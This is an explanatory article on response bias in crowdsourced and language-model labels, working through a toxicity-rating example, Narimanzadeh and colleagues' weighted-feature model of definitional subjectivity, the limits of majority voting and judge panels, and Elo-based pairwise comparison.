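# Response bias in labelled data when raters disagree about what a construct includes

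## What are raters asked to measure, and where can bias enter?

Labelled data are examples that people, or increasingly language models, have sorted or scored so that a machine-learning model can learn to do the same. Some labels record plain facts, such as whether a photo shows a bicycle, while others record judgements, such as whether an online comment is toxic, whether a news article is biased, or which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. Toxicity, bias and helpfulness are constructs, abstract qualities that a researcher wants the labels to record. The comment, article or answer being labelled is an item, and the person or language model that labels it is a rater.

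Raters disagree about what a construct includes, and much of this disagreement averages out. But when many raters count something towards toxicity that the researcher meant to exclude, the labels shift in one direction, and a model trained on them learns the shift. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*, described this as a form of response bias, a term they took from survey research.

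### From a comment to a trained model

A researcher might want a program that flags toxic comments. One of the examples could be this invented comment under a news story about a city budget: "This plan is a damn disgrace, and whoever voted for it should resign."

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that social scientists take two steps to make a broad, contested notion such as toxicity measurable. They first turn it into a construct with an explicit definition, then turn the construct into an instrument, which in labelling is usually a question with fixed answers. The paper examines Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. The API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day. The API's public definition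 of toxicity is a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably drive people out of a discussion.

Bias can enter when a definition is turned into a question for raters. Hartmann and colleagues fault Perspective's annotation scheme because it let raters apply the label for rudeness alone, or for the expected effect alone, where the public definition requires both. The question behind Civil Comments, a well-known archive of comments from news sites, includes both conditions. However, in the wording that Yue (2026) reproduces in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a toxic comment is one that is somewhat likely to "make you leave a discussion", whereas the public definition concerns people in general. Raters with different experience of rough comment sections may therefore answer truthfully and still disagree.

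*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) first described these labels, which cover 1.8 million comments. Each rater chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Suppose four raters read the budget comment, and two choose "toxic", one "hard to say" and one "not toxic". Four is realistic, since two thirds of the comments in Yue's analysis had exactly four raters.

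To combine the raters' answers, Yue counts a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters chose "toxic" or "very toxic", so the budget comment just qualifies. This is a version of majority vote, which gives an item the label that most of its raters chose, but here a tie counts as toxic. If one of the two raters who chose "toxic" had picked "hard to say" instead, the comment would have been labelled not toxic. The rule labels 7.6% of 1.25 million comments toxic, but raters disagreed considerably. When Yue drew one rater at random for each comment and compared the answer with the majority of the others, these raters flagged only about 60% of the comments that the others called toxic.

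Finally, a developer trains a model on the comments and their labels, adjusting it until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The researcher's definition affects this step only through the labels, so the model is trained on the definition as the raters applied it, including anything they added or left out.

Language models now do some of the raters' work. When Yue asked Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, the same four-option question the crowd had answered, it flagged 22.3% of the comments, about three times the share the crowd flagged.

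Chatbot developers collect another kind of label. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and that choice is recorded as a preference label. A reward model learns from many of these labels to score each answer, commonly under the Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer's chance of winning a comparison grows with its lead in score. The reward models in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) learned this way from pairs of answers marked "chosen" and "rejected". Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

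Rating a chatbot's answers for helpfulness is vulnerable at the same early step as labelling text for a toxicity classifier, when raters decide what counts. A rater may count length or a confident tone towards helpfulness, much as another counts swearing towards toxicity. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) contends that the field has worked hard on later steps, such as improving reward models and aggregation, and has given less attention to whether raters' answers measure a real preference.

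### Random error and response bias

A label can miss its target with or without a consistent direction. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, begin from a model that survey researchers and psychologists have used for decades:

*Y* = *μ* + *ε*

In this model, *μ* is the item's true value, *Y* is the label that one rater gives it on one occasion, and *ε* is the error, which has parts that come from the item, the rater and the occasion. In a fact-checking example, a rater marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is as true on one trial and false on the next, perhaps from fatigue. Another rater, who lacks medical knowledge, marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false on both trials.

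The slip about Venus is random error, a deviation from the target with no consistent direction. If such errors are independent, averaging four ratings halves their typical size, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. The mistake about vitamin D has a consistent direction, but only for that rater. Among many well-informed raters, it would add a little scatter. If most raters shared it, the combined label would also be wrong, and adding raters from the same pool would not correct it. Such a shared mistake is response bias, a deviation in a consistent direction between raters' answers and the target construct (the construct as the researcher intends it).

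Survey researchers use "response bias" to describe several kinds of distortion. Newsom's (2025) lecture *Response Biases* covers acquiescence (agreeing with a statement regardless of one's attitude), social desirability (giving the most socially acceptable answer) and extreme responding (favouring the ends of a scale), among others. Newsom describes bias as systematic variation, which may not affect a measure's reliability (the consistency of its results). Raters can therefore agree closely and still share a bias. Careless answering, by contrast, makes results inconsistent without shifting them in any particular direction.

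Many of these habits carry over to labelling. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, point out that a labelling screen looks much like a web survey, and they apply the standard account of how people answer survey questions to it. A respondent understands the question (comprehension), searches memory for what is relevant (retrieval), forms an answer from it (integration) and fits that answer to the options on offer (mapping). People can take shortcuts or misunderstand at each step, and the layout of the screen can encourage this. In one experiment they report, raters looked for hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and flagged more of both when the two questions appeared on separate screens. A later course by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, reports that raters flagged offensive language in 52% to 59% of labels and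 hate speech in 27% to 34%, depending on which of five screen designs they used. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that a rater's state changes during the work, and that the effect on preference labels persists in the reward model.

Disagreement about what a construct includes produces a more specific kind of response bias, which the standard remedy for acquiescence (the tendency to say yes to any question) does not correct. That remedy is to reverse the wording of half the questions. If half the raters answer "Is this comment toxic?" and the other half "Is this comment civil?", those who always say yes push the labels in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. But if a comment about the budget contains swearing, a rater who regards swearing as toxic would answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and both answers push the label towards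 toxic. This rater may have read the question carefully and answered it sincerely, but for a construct that differs from the researcher's.

### Which features count, and how much is enough

Two of the four raters called the budget comment toxic and one called it not toxic. Perhaps the first two count the word "damn" and the other does not. Narimanzadeh and colleagues use the term "definitional subjectivity" for variation between raters in which features count towards a construct and how much weight each feature gets. Their example is profanity, and published definitions often leave its weight open. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists profanity as a separate score beside toxicity, but Hartmann and colleagues observe that Jigsaw did not explain how the separate scores relate to the main one. The Civil Comments question does not mention swearing. By contrast,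 the question about abuse that Yue used for a collection of Reddit entries excludes "profanity not aimed at anyone". A rater who followed that wording would have to disregard the "damn", because it is aimed at a plan rather than a person.

The raters may instead agree about the swearing and everything else in the comment, and all find it mildly hostile, but disagree about whether mild hostility is enough for the label "toxic". This is translational subjectivity, variation between raters in how they turn a perceived strength into a label, for example where they set the threshold. In the survey researchers' sequence, it belongs to the mapping step, while definitional differences arise earlier, in comprehension and integration. Raters who compare two items need no threshold, but they must be able to tell the items apart. Narimanzadeh and colleagues assume that a rater's choice becomes unreliable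 when the difference in perceived strength falls below some small amount.

The HateXplain dataset gives some evidence of the translational kind, because its raters marked the words that justified each label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on which the raters split between "hateful" and "offensive". Some pairs of raters marked exactly the same words but chose different labels. On average, marked words overlapped about as much between raters who disagreed about the label (0.586, where 1 means identical selections) as between raters who agreed (0.568), a difference well within chance. The paper takes this as a sign of differing thresholds. It is better evidence against carelessness than for differing thresholds, since two raters can mark the same slur but give it different weights.

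A split vote on a single comment cannot show whether raters have different thresholds or give weight to different features. Labels on many comments can help distinguish the two. A rater with a low threshold flags more comments of every sort, while a rater who gives weight to one feature flags more of the comments that display it. If that feature is associated with a group of people, the extra flags disproportionately affect that group.

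### The profile picture

Now suppose the site shows raters the budget comment with its author's profile picture, and the researcher wants the author's apparent race to have no effect on the label. Apparent race is an unwanted feature, one that raters count towards the construct but the researcher wants excluded. The target construct is toxicity with the weight of that feature set to zero. If raters, on average, count one apparent race towards toxicity, authors who appear to be of that race will receive more "toxic" labels than others who write the same words.

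The example comes from an October 2023 paper by Narimanzadeh and colleagues in the Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction, in an issue for the conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work (CSCW). Most of the paper compares two ways of collecting and combining labels. The researchers treat the bias as a special case of their model of how raters perceive an item, and describe it as "response bias stemming from the inability of researchers to control unwanted definitional subjectivity".

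The word "unwanted" is essential to that description. By default, Narimanzadeh and colleagues treat the population's average perception as the truth that labels should recover. They compare this to the US Supreme Court's obscenity test in *Roth v. United States* (1957), which relied on an "average person" applying community standards. On that approach, whatever the average rater counts is part of the construct, and definitional subjectivity adds only random error. Bias arises when a researcher decides, for ethical or scientific reasons, that some feature must not count but cannot stop raters from counting it. The same labels could therefore be accurate for a sociologist studying how readers react to the people behind comments, and biased for an engineer building a moderation filter.

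## How do differing definitions turn into a consistent bias?

Narimanzadeh and colleagues use simple algebra to explain how differing definitions can bias labels in one direction. They describe a rater's definition as a list of weights, one for each feature of an item. If one rater counts swearing towards toxicity and another does not, they give that feature different weights. Such variation makes the labels noisier. The labels shift consistently when the average weight on an unwanted feature is not zero.

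### A definition as a list of weights

In the model, a rater notices everything about a comment, scores each feature for toxicity, adds up the scores and turns the total into a label. The features form a long list of numbers, *X*, which might include how many swear words the comment contains and how many people liked it. The rater's definition of toxicity is a second list, *ω*, with a weight for each feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives *θ*, the strength of toxicity that this rater perceives:

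*θ* = *X*₁*ω*₁ + *X*₂*ω*₂ + *X*₃*ω*₃ + …

The budget comment contains one swear word and one call for people to resign. A rater who gives swearing a weight of 0.5 and calls to resign a weight of 0.4 perceives a strength of 0.9. Another rater, who gives swearing no weight but agrees about the call to resign, perceives 0.4. (In the full model, the squares of each rater's weights must add up to 1. These numbers ignore that rule to keep the arithmetic simple.)

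Labels should recover the average perception, which is the average of *θ* across the population of raters. The more raters' perceptions vary, the further the average of a small group is likely to be from the population average.

Researchers who build reward models use the same form. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) give each chatbot answer a set of features that all raters share, and each rater a personal set of weights. An answer's score for a rater is again the weighted sum of the answer's features.

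In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether real raters behave like this, using language models as the raters. They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of chatbot answers, both overall and on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and correctness. They then fitted a weight for each attribute to best predict a model's overall choices from its attribute judgements.

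The raters mostly perceived the same things. After the researchers set aside two models that strongly favoured an answer for its position on the page, pairs of raters agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons even when they chose different winners. They differed much more in how they weighted the attributes. The correlation between two raters' weights averaged 0.61, although each rater's own weights were nearly the same when the researchers fitted them to different halves of the data. On 21 pairs of answers that had mostly divided the models, seven human raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices. The human evidence is limited because the researchers hand-picked the pairs and the attributes.

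The high average also hides disagreement about some very important attributes. When two models chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time about which answer was more factually accurate. Narimanzadeh and colleagues treat an item's features as objective facts that every rater observes alike, which is too simple for an attribute like accuracy. Some disagreement that looks like a difference in how raters weight attributes will be a difference in what they perceived.

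### When the weights lean one way

If a researcher accepts whatever raters count towards toxicity, the average of *θ* is the target, and differences in weights add only random error.

Now suppose the researcher wants to leave out one feature, *X*ᵤ (u for "unwanted"). The target is the same sum without that feature, so each rater's perception misses it by *X*ᵤ*ω*ᵤ. Some raters may miss it upwards and others downwards. Averaged over all raters, the miss for that item is:

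bias = *X*ᵤ × the mean of *ω*ᵤ

An unwanted feature adds only random error, not bias, if the weights raters give it average zero. For example, if half the raters give a feature a weight of 0.5, half give it −0.5, and a comment has the feature at strength 1, the average of four randomly chosen raters will typically be off by about 0.25. The average of a hundred will typically be off by about 0.05. In both cases, the error is equally likely to be in either direction.

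Raters' political opinions could work in this way. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju designed a task in which raters label statements on controversial topics as "biased" or "neutral", following a guideline with examples, and then give their own opinion on each topic. They expected a rater who opposes legal abortion to be more likely to call a harsh anti-abortion statement neutral. One remedy they proposed was to balance raters of different opinions. In the model, this works if the opposing weights are equally strong and so cancel.

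They also have to cancel among the people who do the labelling. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for such tasks, are younger and more often white than the US population. A feature's weights may therefore average zero across the country but clearly above or below zero on the platform.

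When the average is not zero, the label of every item that displays the feature shifts in proportion to how strongly the item displays it, and items without the feature are unaffected. Raising the threshold for all comments would not fix this, because it would also change labels that were unbiased.

The profile picture shows how few raters this takes. Suppose ten raters read the budget comment, and all of them perceive a strength of 0.9 from its words alone. A comment counts as toxic at 1.0, so this one falls short by 0.1. The picture suggests that the author belongs to a particular racial group. Six raters ignore it, but four give it a weight of 0.5:

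| | Six raters | Four raters | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength from the words | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weight on the picture | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Perceived strength | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The average is now 0.1 above the threshold, although most raters ignored the picture. The average for the same words under a different picture would have stayed at 0.9.

If the site counted votes instead of averaging strengths, this comment would narrowly avoid the label "toxic", with four votes for it and six against. With a threshold of half the votes, only one of the six would need to find the words slightly harsher than the others did, compared with five raters if there were no picture. Voting doesn't generally protect against the bias, and in a simulation that Narimanzadeh and colleagues built on this model, it tended to make the bias larger.

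For preference labels, only the difference between the two answers matters. If a researcher wants raters to disregard length but every rater gives it weight, the bias in a comparison is that weight multiplied by the difference in length, so length causes no bias between answers of equal length. Suppose each extra hundred words adds 0.2 to an answer's perceived strength, and one of two otherwise equal answers is 200 words longer. The longer answer's perceived strength is then 0.4 higher, and under the Bradley-Terry model it wins about 60% of comparisons when it should win half.

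Fleisig and colleagues complain that work on labelling often confuses bias in this statistical sense with prejudice against a group, and give the paper by Narimanzadeh and colleagues as an example. They worry that researchers who treat the average label as the truth will regard anyone whose label is far from it as biased, when that person may know more about the context than the others.

The model supports them. If nine of the ten raters gave the picture a weight of 0.5 and the tenth ignored it, the average weight would be 0.45, and the tenth rater would be furthest from it. A researcher who removed outliers to improve quality would remove the only accurate rater. The model is harder to blame for the confusion, because it keeps the researcher's target separate from the raters' average and includes prejudice only as a possible reason for choosing that target. Whether a given feature should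 be unwanted is a separate dispute.

### Bias without disagreement

The formula for the bias includes the average weight but not the spread of weights, so labels can be biased even when raters agree completely. If all ten give the picture a weight of 0.5, they all perceive the budget comment at 1.4 and call it toxic. The bias is then 0.5, which is larger than when only four of them counted the picture.

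"Unwanted definitional subjectivity" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the cause, because subjectivity means variation between raters, and the bias can occur without it. Variation is often a useful sign that raters may be counting something the researcher wants excluded, but they may also be counting it when they agree.

Agreement between raters is nevertheless a common check on label quality. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that label errors can distort a study's conclusions even when agreement is high. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) gives the example of checking a bathroom scale against the one at the doctor's office. A comparable check for the profile picture would be to show raters the same words under different pictures.

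Language models may be especially prone to sharing a bias. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), models scored chatbot answers on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and also gave an overall verdict. Overall scores tracked style scores almost exactly, while most of the answering systems received nearly identical safety scores. Different judges showed much the same pattern, so a researcher who wanted correctness to dominate could not have discovered the problem by checking whether the judges agreed. The correlation does not prove that style caused the verdicts. The paper notes that the five criteria are not necessarily independent, and a judge that already liked an answer might also have rated its style generously.

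### Why the researcher cannot simply exclude the feature

One possible solution is to tell raters to ignore the author's race. In the model, a perfect instruction would set every rater's weight on the unwanted feature to zero. Instructions do influence labels. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) found that the content of a definition consistently affects how both people and language models rate the same articles.

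An instruction can only cover features the researcher has thought of. A reader of the budget comment might notice the author's name, spelling, dialect, apparent age or number of followers, as well as the picture, and any of these could affect how hostile the words seem. Narimanzadeh and colleagues describe the possible features as effectively infinite, so an instruction can name only a few, and raters remain free to count the rest.

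Whether a rater has made an error depends on the instructions. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes errors, where a rater fails to follow the instructions, from ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the answer, and subjectivity, where the answer depends on the rater's own values or beliefs. If the instructions never mention the picture, a rater who counts it has not disobeyed them, and the remedy is to improve the instructions. A rater who counts it despite being told not to has made an error, for which the paper lists retraining, feedback and filtering out raters. Those measures assume that somebody can tell which raters are counting the picture.

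Raters may not know what weights they are applying. Narimanzadeh and colleagues note that some of these weights are deep-rooted biases, and that explicitly warning raters about them can fail. For preference labels, Barreto and colleagues note that people often cannot fully explain why they prefer one answer and may be unaware of some of the features behind their choices. The researchers' method therefore infers features and weights from choices alone. This is convenient for a developer who wants to personalise a chatbot, but it also lets an unwanted weight pass into the labels without anyone having identified it. Draws, Rieger and colleagues observe in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* that raters' cognitive biases go unnoticed in practice unless researchers specifically assess or control for them.

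A list of the features that should count also leaves raters to decide how much weight to give each one when they conflict. Cao and colleagues gave four language models a list of six criteria for each dataset, chosen because they best predicted its reference labels. All four models then agreed with those labels more often. Three models' weights also moved closer to the weights that best fitted the reference labels, but those of the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, moved further away.

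### How well the assumptions hold

The model assumes that raters judge an item by a weighted sum of its features, so each feature contributes the same amount whatever else the item contains. This is a fairly good approximation. Cao and colleagues found that weighted sums predicted about 82% of each model's overall choices, whereas any two models agreed with each other on 74% of pairs on average. They caution that a good fit does not mean the models actually combine features this way.

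Raters might, for instance, ignore the profile picture when a comment is polite but count it when the comment contains swearing. Narimanzadeh and colleagues allow for this by adding the combination "picture and swearing" to the list as a feature, so that the bias formula applies to it. A researcher who tested only polite comments would find no bias, although it was present in the comments most likely to be flagged. Adding combinations makes the list of features much longer, since 87 attributes form 3,741 pairs.

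Weights may also change with the task. Cao and colleagues found that preferred answers tended to be wordier in one dataset and less wordy in another. Averaging the two could make length seem to have had little effect, even though it had pushed the labels in opposite directions.

The assumption that features are independent causes more trouble. Suppose people who appear to belong to one racial group tend to write in a particular dialect. A rater who ignores the picture but counts the dialect gives apparent race a weight of zero, so the formula shows no bias from the picture. Comments by that group still receive more "toxic" labels, because dialect acts as a proxy, a permitted feature correlated with an unwanted one. If the two features always occurred together, researchers could estimate only the sum of their weights and could not tell which feature the raters had counted, however much data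 they had. The formula correctly describes what raters do with a given feature, but researchers may be unable to estimate its weight from ordinary labels.

The rule that each rater's squared weights add up to 1 matters less, and Narimanzadeh and colleagues call it arbitrary. It makes the formula inexact, because a rater who gives weight to the picture must give less to everything else. If the picture has a weight of 0.5 and the other weights keep their proportions, they shrink by about 13%. For the four raters who counted the picture, the words of the budget comment would then contribute 0.78 instead of 0.9, and the average of all ten raters would be 1.05 instead of 1.1. The comment would still cross the threshold, but by half as much.

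Finally, the model assumes that raters' perceptions of an item cluster around a single peak. Narimanzadeh and colleagues justify this with the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many small, varied contributions tends towards a bell curve. The argument weakens when one feature matters a lot to some raters and not at all to others. Of the ten raters, for example, six perceive the budget comment at 0.9 and four at 1.4, and nobody perceives it at the average of 1.1.

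Real labels also show such splits. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found polarised ratings in four datasets on toxicity and hate speech. Raters' race and gender accounted for some of the polarisation, but part of it could not have come from any grouping of the raters, known or unknown. Narimanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of opinions may have more than one peak, but argue that the average is still often a useful target.

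The bias formula still holds when opinion is split, because averages add up in the same way whatever the shape of the distribution. The split is a problem for a researcher who accepts whatever raters count as toxic and treats their average as the truth. If opinion has two peaks, that average may be a level of toxicity that hardly anyone perceives.

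## Why do more raters or better vote counting not remove it?

Collecting more labels or combining them with a better formula works well against random error but does much less to reduce a bias that raters share. New raters from the same pool tend to count the same unwanted feature, and a better formula is still based only on the raters' answers.

### Averaging more answers

Suppose the ten raters who read the budget comment represent a large pool, in which 60% ignore the profile picture and 40% give it a weight of 0.5. A researcher draws *n* raters at random and averages the strengths they perceive. The target is 0.9, the strength of the words alone. The average will usually miss it, partly because the whole pool averages 1.1 and partly because the *n* raters may not match the pool. If the researcher could repeat the draw many times, the squared misses would average:

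expected squared error = bias² + variance / *n*

The bias is 0.2, so its square is 0.04. The variance is the average squared distance of the raters' weights from their mean, which comes to 0.06.

| Raters | Variance / *n* | Bias² | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.042 |
| 300 | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 0.0402 |

With two raters, the bias already contributes more to the error than the variance does. Going from 3 raters to 300 reduces the typical error (the square root of the last column) only from about 0.245 to 0.2.

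Extra raters can also make the mistaken result look more certain. Researchers often report an average plus or minus two standard errors. With 3 raters that margin is about 0.28, so a range centred on 1.1 would include the target of 0.9. With 300 raters the margin is about 0.03, so the range would run from 1.07 to 1.13. That range excludes the target and lies above the threshold of 1.0, so the researcher would confidently conclude that the comment is toxic.

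A systematic error that shifts every score equally may do little harm to later analysis. In simulated data from *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, students with more specific goals performed better, with a true slope of 0.50. Raising every specificity score by one point left the estimated slope at 0.49, whereas random errors shrank it to 0.29.

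An unwanted feature, however, shifts the scores of only the items that have it. If the profile picture adds 0.2 to some authors' toxicity scores, any comparison between those authors and the others will be wrong by 0.2.

### Counting votes

Many projects count votes instead of averaging strengths. A vote records only whether a rater's perceived strength passes the threshold, so a rater at 1.01 and a rater at 1.4 have the same influence. In the pool, 40% of raters call the budget comment toxic, all of them because of the picture. If three raters vote, the majority is wrong when at least two of them count the picture, which has a probability of:

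3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

If 60% of the pool counted the picture, the probability would be 0.648. Adding votes moves the two figures further apart:

| Votes | Majority wrong if 40% of raters vote wrongly | Majority wrong if 60% of raters vote wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| 9 | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| 99 | 2% | 98% |

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters decide independently and each is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the number of voters grows. By the same mathematics, if each voter is more likely to be wrong, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches 1. Majority voting therefore amplifies an unwanted definition that most raters hold and suppresses one that few hold.

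For the budget comment, voting works better than averaging. The average of 300 raters would almost always be above the threshold, although most of the pool ignores the picture. A majority of 300 would almost always vote "not toxic", because the result of a vote depends on the median rater, who gives the picture no weight. If 60% of the pool counted the picture, the median rater would give it a weight of 0.5, and the vote would come out as though every rater did.

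How much voting matters also depends on the strength of the words. If it is only 0.4, a rater who counts the picture perceives 0.9 and still votes "not toxic". The picture then changes no votes, although it raises the average strength by 0.2. If the words have a strength of 1.2, everyone votes "toxic" with or without the picture. The picture can change votes only on comments whose words fall short of the threshold by 0.5 or less.

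Narimanzadeh and colleagues claim more broadly that majority voting inflates bias. They reason that it discards the minority's answers, which are not a random subset of the ratings. This can remove up to a third of the ratings with three votes and nearly half with many. They concede in a footnote that voting could reduce the bias for some distributions of weights, but they consider such cases too idiosyncratic to rely on.

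Majority labels are less biased than single raters' labels whenever the unwanted feature changes the votes of fewer than half the raters, so the exception matters more than a footnote suggests. But Narimanzadeh and colleagues are right that researchers cannot rely on it, because they would need to know how many raters count the feature, and finding that out would already involve measuring much of the problem.

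### Recruiting different raters

Condorcet's theorem also requires independent errors. Raters who count the same unwanted feature make mistakes on the same items, so a researcher might try to recruit raters who differ from one another. With language models, this usually means a panel of models from several companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested such a panel. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, whose majority Kohli treated as the correct answer. The models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model (71.8%) and well below the roughly 94% expected if the models had erred independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have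 produced fewer than one.

Kohli expressed the overlap as an effective number of votes, using a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel had about 2.2 effective votes. Kohli could not have raised this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, by adding more similar judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Mixing models from different companies hardly helped, because two models from the same company had errors only slightly more correlated than two from different companies. Human raters' errors were less correlated, but ten human labels were still worth only about four to six independent ones.

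When most judges misread a single item, their shared mistake is a bias in the earlier sense. Across a thousand items, only some of which provoke the mistake, it appears as a correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli's test may still miss an important kind of bias, because if the 100 people shared one, their majority would include it and a model that avoided it would lose marks.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between repeated votes from Qwen3 models, and of 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax, a stronger judge. At a correlation of 0.95, Kohli's formula gives at most 1.05 effective votes, however many the researcher collects. Using a stronger judge helped more. In a test that padded answers with harmless filler, the measured bias towards longer answers was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3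 model but about 0.13 for MiniMax.

### Comparing two items at a time

Narimanzadeh and colleagues instead propose showing raters two comments and asking them to pick the more toxic one or call them equal. Since this needs no threshold for what counts as toxic, strict and lenient raters give the same answer if they perceive the same level of toxicity in each comment.

The weight raters give the profile picture cancels out only when both authors have that picture or neither does, just as length causes no bias between answers of equal length. If half the comments come from authors with the picture, about half of randomly chosen pairs will include exactly one such comment. A researcher could leave those pairs out, but would then have two separate rankings and no way to compare comments across them.

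To turn choices into scores, Narimanzadeh and colleagues use the Elo system, best known for rating chess players. Each comment starts with a rating *R* of zero. Before each comparison, the system predicts the chance that a rater will pick comment A over comment B. In its standard form, the prediction is:

*E*ᴬ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ)/400))

After the rater has chosen, A's rating changes to:

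*R*ᴬ(new) = *R*ᴬ + *k*(*S*ᴬ − *E*ᴬ)

*S*ᴬ is 1 if the rater picked A, 0 if the rater picked B and 0.5 for a tie. *k* sets the largest possible change in A's rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose *k* is 20 and both comments have a rating of zero. Each has a predicted chance of 0.5 of being picked, so the one the rater picks rises to 10 and the other falls to −10. If a comment rated 200 is later compared with one rated −200, the higher-rated comment has a predicted chance of 0.91. It gains about 2 points if the rater picks it and loses about 18 if the rater picks the other. Because the order of the comparisons affects the result, Narimanzadeh and colleagues run through them repeatedly in random order until the ratings settle. The predicted chances follow the same Bradley-Terry model that developers use for reward models, but on a different scale.

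*Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021) lists several drawbacks of comparisons. Comparing every item with every other takes many judgements, and raters who see only two items at a time can easily contradict themselves. Converting the choices into scores with a system such as Elo also tends to require assumptions about how evenly the items are spaced.

Another difficulty is that a positive label only means "more toxic than the average comment in this collection". Each comparison transfers points from one item to the other, so the average rating stays at zero, and Narimanzadeh and colleagues label an item positive if its rating is above zero. In the Civil Comments data, where Yue's rule labelled 7.6% of comments toxic, a cut-off at the average would flag far more. The researcher can choose another cut-off, but cannot tell from the comparisons alone where it should be.

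### The simulation

To compare voting with Elo ratings, Narimanzadeh and colleagues simulated 512 items and 100 raters. They drew each item's true rating from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an item's correct label was positive if its true rating was above 0. Raters perceived each rating with some error, and each rater had a different threshold, with an average of 0. For voting, three raters voted on each item. For Elo, raters compared randomly chosen pairs of items.

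When perceptions varied but there was no unwanted feature, the two methods were about equally accurate for the same number of tasks. Comparison became the more accurate method as the number of comparisons grew. It also did better when raters' thresholds differed more.

To test bias, Narimanzadeh and colleagues gave each item a 50% chance of carrying an unwanted feature. They drew each rater's weight on that feature from a skewed distribution, 2·Beta(2,16) − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1 with a mean of about −0.78. On average, raters therefore perceived an item with the feature as about 0.78 weaker than it was. The resulting bias was generally much smaller with comparison than with voting, but neither method removed it. The researchers say that reducing the bias itself requires other steps.

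This simulation covers only the situation in which voting should do badly. Under the distribution it used, only about one rater in 7,000 would give the feature a positive weight, so nearly every simulated rater shared the unwanted definition. The result is consistent with majority voting preserving a definition that most raters share, but it provides no evidence about a definition that only a minority holds.

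The way bias was measured also makes comparison look better than voting. Narimanzadeh and colleagues averaged the difference between assigned and correct labels only over items that had the feature. In the voting condition, the raters' thresholds stayed centred on 0 regardless of the feature. In the comparison condition, zero was the average item as raters perceived it. The feature lowered the perceived value of half the items by 0.78, so that average fell by 0.39. Relative to Elo's zero, items with the feature were therefore 0.39 too low and items without it 0.39 too high.

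A rough calculation that ignores sampling noise gives the share of items that would receive a positive label:

| | Correct labels | Threshold fixed at 0 | Threshold at the perceived average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with the feature | 50% | 22% | 35% |
| Items without the feature | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Gap | 0 points | 28 points | 30 points |

Among items with the feature, the bias falls from 28 points to 15. But the gap between items with and without the feature does not shrink, because items without it now receive too many positive labels. This change would therefore not help a moderation filter treat two groups of authors alike. Comparison does help when raters have different thresholds, but the simulation is weak evidence that comparison reduces the bias from an unwanted feature.

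Narimanzadeh and colleagues also collected comparisons from real people, but for another purpose. They paired each of 41 Twitter conversations about climate change with every other, which gave 820 pairs. Two Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair by choosing the conversation in which participants disagreed more, for a total of 1,640 tasks.

The researchers used the ratings from all 1,640 answers as a benchmark and tested how well smaller random samples reproduced them. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to *N* log *N*, where *N* is the number of items. Doubling the number of items slightly more than doubles the comparisons needed, even though it roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. Comparison therefore takes far less work than people had assumed.

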